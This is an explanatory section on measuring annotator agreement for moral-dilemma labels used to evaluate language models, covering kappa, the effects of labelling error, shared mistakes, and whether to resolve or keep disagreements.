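Kappa is also imprecise when a label is rare. The kappa of 0.29 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.65. It would have been 0.54 if the annotators had agreed on "means" for two of the disputed stories, one that only the first annotator had labelled "means" and one that only the second had.

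A researcher should publish the table of counts for each feature, with percentage agreement, agreement on each label, and kappa with its confidence interval. AC1 is worth adding when one label is rare, but it should not replace kappa. All of these should use the labels the annotators gave before any discussion. If agreement on "means" is low because there are only a handful of such stories, the researcher should label more of them.

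### What researchers have published

Nie and colleagues took their moral labels from earlier work, so they give no agreement figures for the separate features. Their appendix does report how much their two experts overlapped in the words they marked as support for a label. Overlap is the number of items both people marked divided by the number either marked. If each marks ten words and eight are the same, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. The average for the moral stories was 0.84, but this covers only cases where both experts thought the feature was present. For a separate set of stories about causation, where the experts chose the labels themselves, the overlap in labels was 0.89, and neither figure is adjusted for agreement by chance.

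Some researchers now use language models as raters. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied whether open models act against their own moral judgement. Claude and GPT models wrote the scenarios, and models from the same two families checked them. In one set of 270 scenarios, following a written approval procedure lets a loss fall on someone who isn't present, and breaking it prevents the loss. Both raters had to pick which action was more likely to harm others and which followed the procedure.

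| Source | What the raters decided | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Means or side effect; who benefits | None: labels taken from earlier papers |
| Nie and colleagues | Which words support a moral label | Overlap of 0.84 |
| Shafiei and colleagues | Which option benefits the described person | Fleiss' kappa of 0.92 |
| Shafiei and colleagues | Whether the person's status is good, bad or neutral | Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 |
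| Shafiei and colleagues | Which option to choose, before and after reading the consequences | Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 and 0.36 |
| Yang and colleagues | Means or side effect; self-benefit | None: a program sets the labels |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Which action harms others; which follows the rule | Both raters gave the expected answers for 264 of 270 scenarios |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Which option is right | One rater matched the intended answer in 262 of 288 scenarios |

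None of these sources reports chance-corrected agreement between annotators on whether a harm is a means or a side effect. None reports it for self-benefit either, because the person described in the dilemmas of Shafiei and colleagues is not always the one who acts.

The figure of 0.92 is still impressive. From the agreement and kappa for each pair of annotators, we can work out that chance agreement was about 50%, so a rare label isn't distorting the result. The three annotators were unanimous about the benefit in 94 of the 100 dilemmas. But the question was easy, because there were only two options and the form had already asked them to rate each option's effect on the person.

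Benefit is probably easier to label than intention, at least when the story mentions the gain, but there is little direct evidence. The early language model that Nie and colleagues used as a labeller did about 20 percentage points better on benefit than on means and side effects. With 48 passages for each feature, the gap is suggestive but not conclusive, and people may not have the same difficulties as an old model. To settle the question, the same annotators would have to label both features in the same stories.

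### What labelling errors do to results

Labelling errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose that half the stories in a collection involve harm as a means and half involve a side effect, and that annotators mislabel a proportion e of each kind. Let S be the true approval rate for side effects and M the true rate for means. The stories labelled "side effect" are then a mixture, and so are those labelled "means":

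Approval when labelled "side effect" = (1 − e)S + eM

Approval when labelled "means" = (1 − e)M + eS

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − 2e)(S − M), so the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. A true gap of 20 points will appear as 16 points when annotators get 10% of the labels wrong and as 10 points when they get 25% wrong. At 50% the gap disappears because the labels carry no information.

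If two annotators make mistakes independently, we can estimate their error rate e from how often they agree. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Chance agreement Pe is 0.5 for balanced labels, so kappa is 1 − 4e(1 − e) = (1 − 2e)². A gap measured with one annotator's labels is therefore the true gap multiplied by the square root of kappa. A true gap of 20 points will appear as about 18 with a kappa of 0.84, and about 14 with a kappa of 0.5.

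Labelling errors do more damage when one label is rare. Suppose that only 6 stories in every 100 involve harm as a means, and annotators mislabel 4% of each kind. They will correctly label just under six stories as "means" but also give that label to nearly four side effects, so about 40% of the stories labelled "means" will be wrong. A true gap of 20 points between the two kinds of story would then be measured as about 12. If the two kinds were equally common, the same error rate would reduce the gap only to about 18.

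Agreement figures matter most when a study finds no clear effect. Nie and colleagues found no clear preference for side effects in any model, but errors in the labels they reused could have hidden a small preference. Without an agreement figure for those labels, nobody can estimate how large a preference the errors might have hidden.

The formula also assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to how people answer. If annotators tend to call a harm intended when they find it repellent, their errors can create a false difference in approval between the two labels. For example, a test might have 100 "means" stories and 100 "side effect" stories, with half of each kind gruesome, and readers might approve of 40% of the gruesome acts and 60% of the others, regardless of whether the harm is a means. If annotators mislabel 10 of the gruesome side effects as "means", average approval will be about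 49% for stories labelled "means" and 51% for those labelled "side effect", a gap due entirely to the labelling errors.

### Annotators who share a mistake

Agreement statistics compare annotators with one another, so they can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. If two annotators think "accidental" means "unforeseen", they may agree perfectly on Christensen's dilemmas and still mislabel every side effect.

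Adding annotators helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three people gets 10% of the labels wrong independently, a majority vote will be wrong about 2.8% of the time. If all three get the same 10% wrong because they learned the same faulty rule, the majority vote will still be wrong 10% of the time.

Annotators can also agree on something other than what the researcher wants to know. Shafiei and colleagues say in their main text that the "status" label records whether a person plays a good, bad or neutral role. But the guidelines told annotators to record whether the description used positive, negative or neutral words, and gave "poor" as an example of a negative one. Someone who is merely poor could therefore be labelled "bad". The annotators applied the guidelines fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.71, but this doesn't show that the label measures a person's role in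 the dilemma.

A researcher can have several language models label thousands of stories and obtain very high agreement, but an overall figure can hide a failure on one feature. Nie and colleagues tested an early model that was 70.9% accurate overall but failed on means and side effects. Its best result, 86% on whether the agent acts on the threat or on its victims, seems to come from only ten passages. Some of the stories are also hard to classify, so a model that disagrees with the published labels is not always wrong.

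The raters in Reblitz-Richardson's study were much newer, and the study kept only the 264 scenarios for which both raters gave the expected answer to both questions. The raters saw the two actions in random order and without labels, so they can't have reached this result by always choosing the first. In the main set of scenarios, a rater from the other company found three in which the writer had apparently swapped the options' labels, so model raters can evidently catch some outright errors.

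But in almost all of the 270 scenarios, the correct answers were that following the rule causes the harm and breaking the rule prevents it. The raters therefore had few chances to show that they would notice an exception. If each rater had given an unexpected answer to the same question in three scenarios, with no scenario in common, their percentage agreement on that question would be 98%, but their kappa would be about −0.01.

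The two raters might also miss the same things. Claude wrote half the scenarios and GPT the other half, so one rater always came from the same family as the writer. Even models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and may fill in the missing details of a brief story in the same way.

Reblitz-Richardson also personally checked ten of the 264 scenarios and found that all ten fitted the design. Even if those ten were a random sample, the result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level. To be equally confident that fewer than 5% of the scenarios are faulty, someone would have to check 59 randomly chosen scenarios and find no errors. Researchers could also plant deliberately faulty scenarios and count how many the raters reject.

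Neither rater had to say whether the harm was intended or whether the agent gained from it. The scenarios were meant to let the agent break the rule without personal gain, so in effect they were all labelled "no self-benefit". The raters' agreement on other questions is not evidence that this label was correct.

### Settling disagreements or keeping them

Researchers disagree about what to do when annotators give different answers. Some treat the difference as noise, settle it by a majority vote or an expert's decision, and publish one answer. Others think it often reflects a real difference between people, which a single answer would hide. The strength of each argument depends on whether the annotators are assigning labels or giving moral verdicts.

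The case for settling disagreements is stronger for labels, because the answer usually depends on what is in the story. Someone who says that Hanna needs the farmer's tractor to be wrecked to save the village has misread Sluice. Keeping that answer as a minority view would make the labels less accurate without representing anybody's considered opinion. If two annotators disagree because the story leaves something out, the expert should usually choose "cannot tell" instead of siding with one of them.

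Some disagreements will remain even after careful reading. Two annotators may both understand Dog and still disagree about whether the man's wounds are a means, because they have different views about closeness. An expert can impose a rule to make the labels consistent, but that consistency doesn't show that the rule is right. It is better to publish both sets of labels and run the analysis on each, because readers need to know if a model seems to object to harm as a means under only one set.

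Untrained readers' impressions of intention may also be worth keeping. Readers who think that Noor intended the residents' loss may condemn her for that reason, even if a trained annotator would call the loss a side effect. However, what readers believe about an agent's intention is different from what her plan requires, so a researcher interested in both should record the readers' impressions as ratings, separate from the label.

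When annotators judge moral dilemmas, their disagreement is often the thing worth measuring. Shafiei and colleagues had three annotators choose between two options in each of 100 dilemmas. The pairwise agreement implies that the annotators were unanimous in 49 dilemmas and split two to one in the other 51. After reading the consequences, they still split in 48. The researchers used the majority answer each time, so in about half the dilemmas one annotator could have reversed the result by choosing differently.

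Those splits also affect how we should read a model's score. The models' choices matched the majority choice among annotators' first answers in 62% to 88% of dilemmas. An average annotator matched that majority only 83% of the time, even though their own vote counted towards it.

Nie and colleagues kept more of the disagreement by labelling near-even splits as ambiguous. In one of their clearer cases, participants overwhelmingly refused to kill five children in an orphanage to save hundreds of others. The label "no" alone would not distinguish that story from one that 55% of people rejected.

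The 25 answers per story give only a rough estimate of the population's view. If the population were evenly divided about a story, the share of yes answers in a sample of 25 would fall outside 40% to 60% about 23% of the time, and the story would count as a clear yes or no.

Some disagreement about verdicts is also noise, because people misread questions or click without thinking. Nie and colleagues rejected answers from participants who had spent too little time on them. Asking the same person again in slightly different words can help distinguish a firm minority view from indecision. When Reblitz-Richardson paraphrased scenarios for a small language model, OLMo-3-7B, it named the same option as right in only 70% of them. A single answer from a rater this inconsistent is weak evidence of a settled opinion.

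A developer who keeps every verdict can still decide how a model should behave, and can see how many people that decision goes against. This answers the strongest practical objection to keeping them all, which is that a developer eventually has to make that decision. The decision also need not follow an option's label. For example, Reblitz-Richardson confirmed that breaking the rule was the "violating" choice in all ten scenarios checked by hand, but would have broken it in nine.
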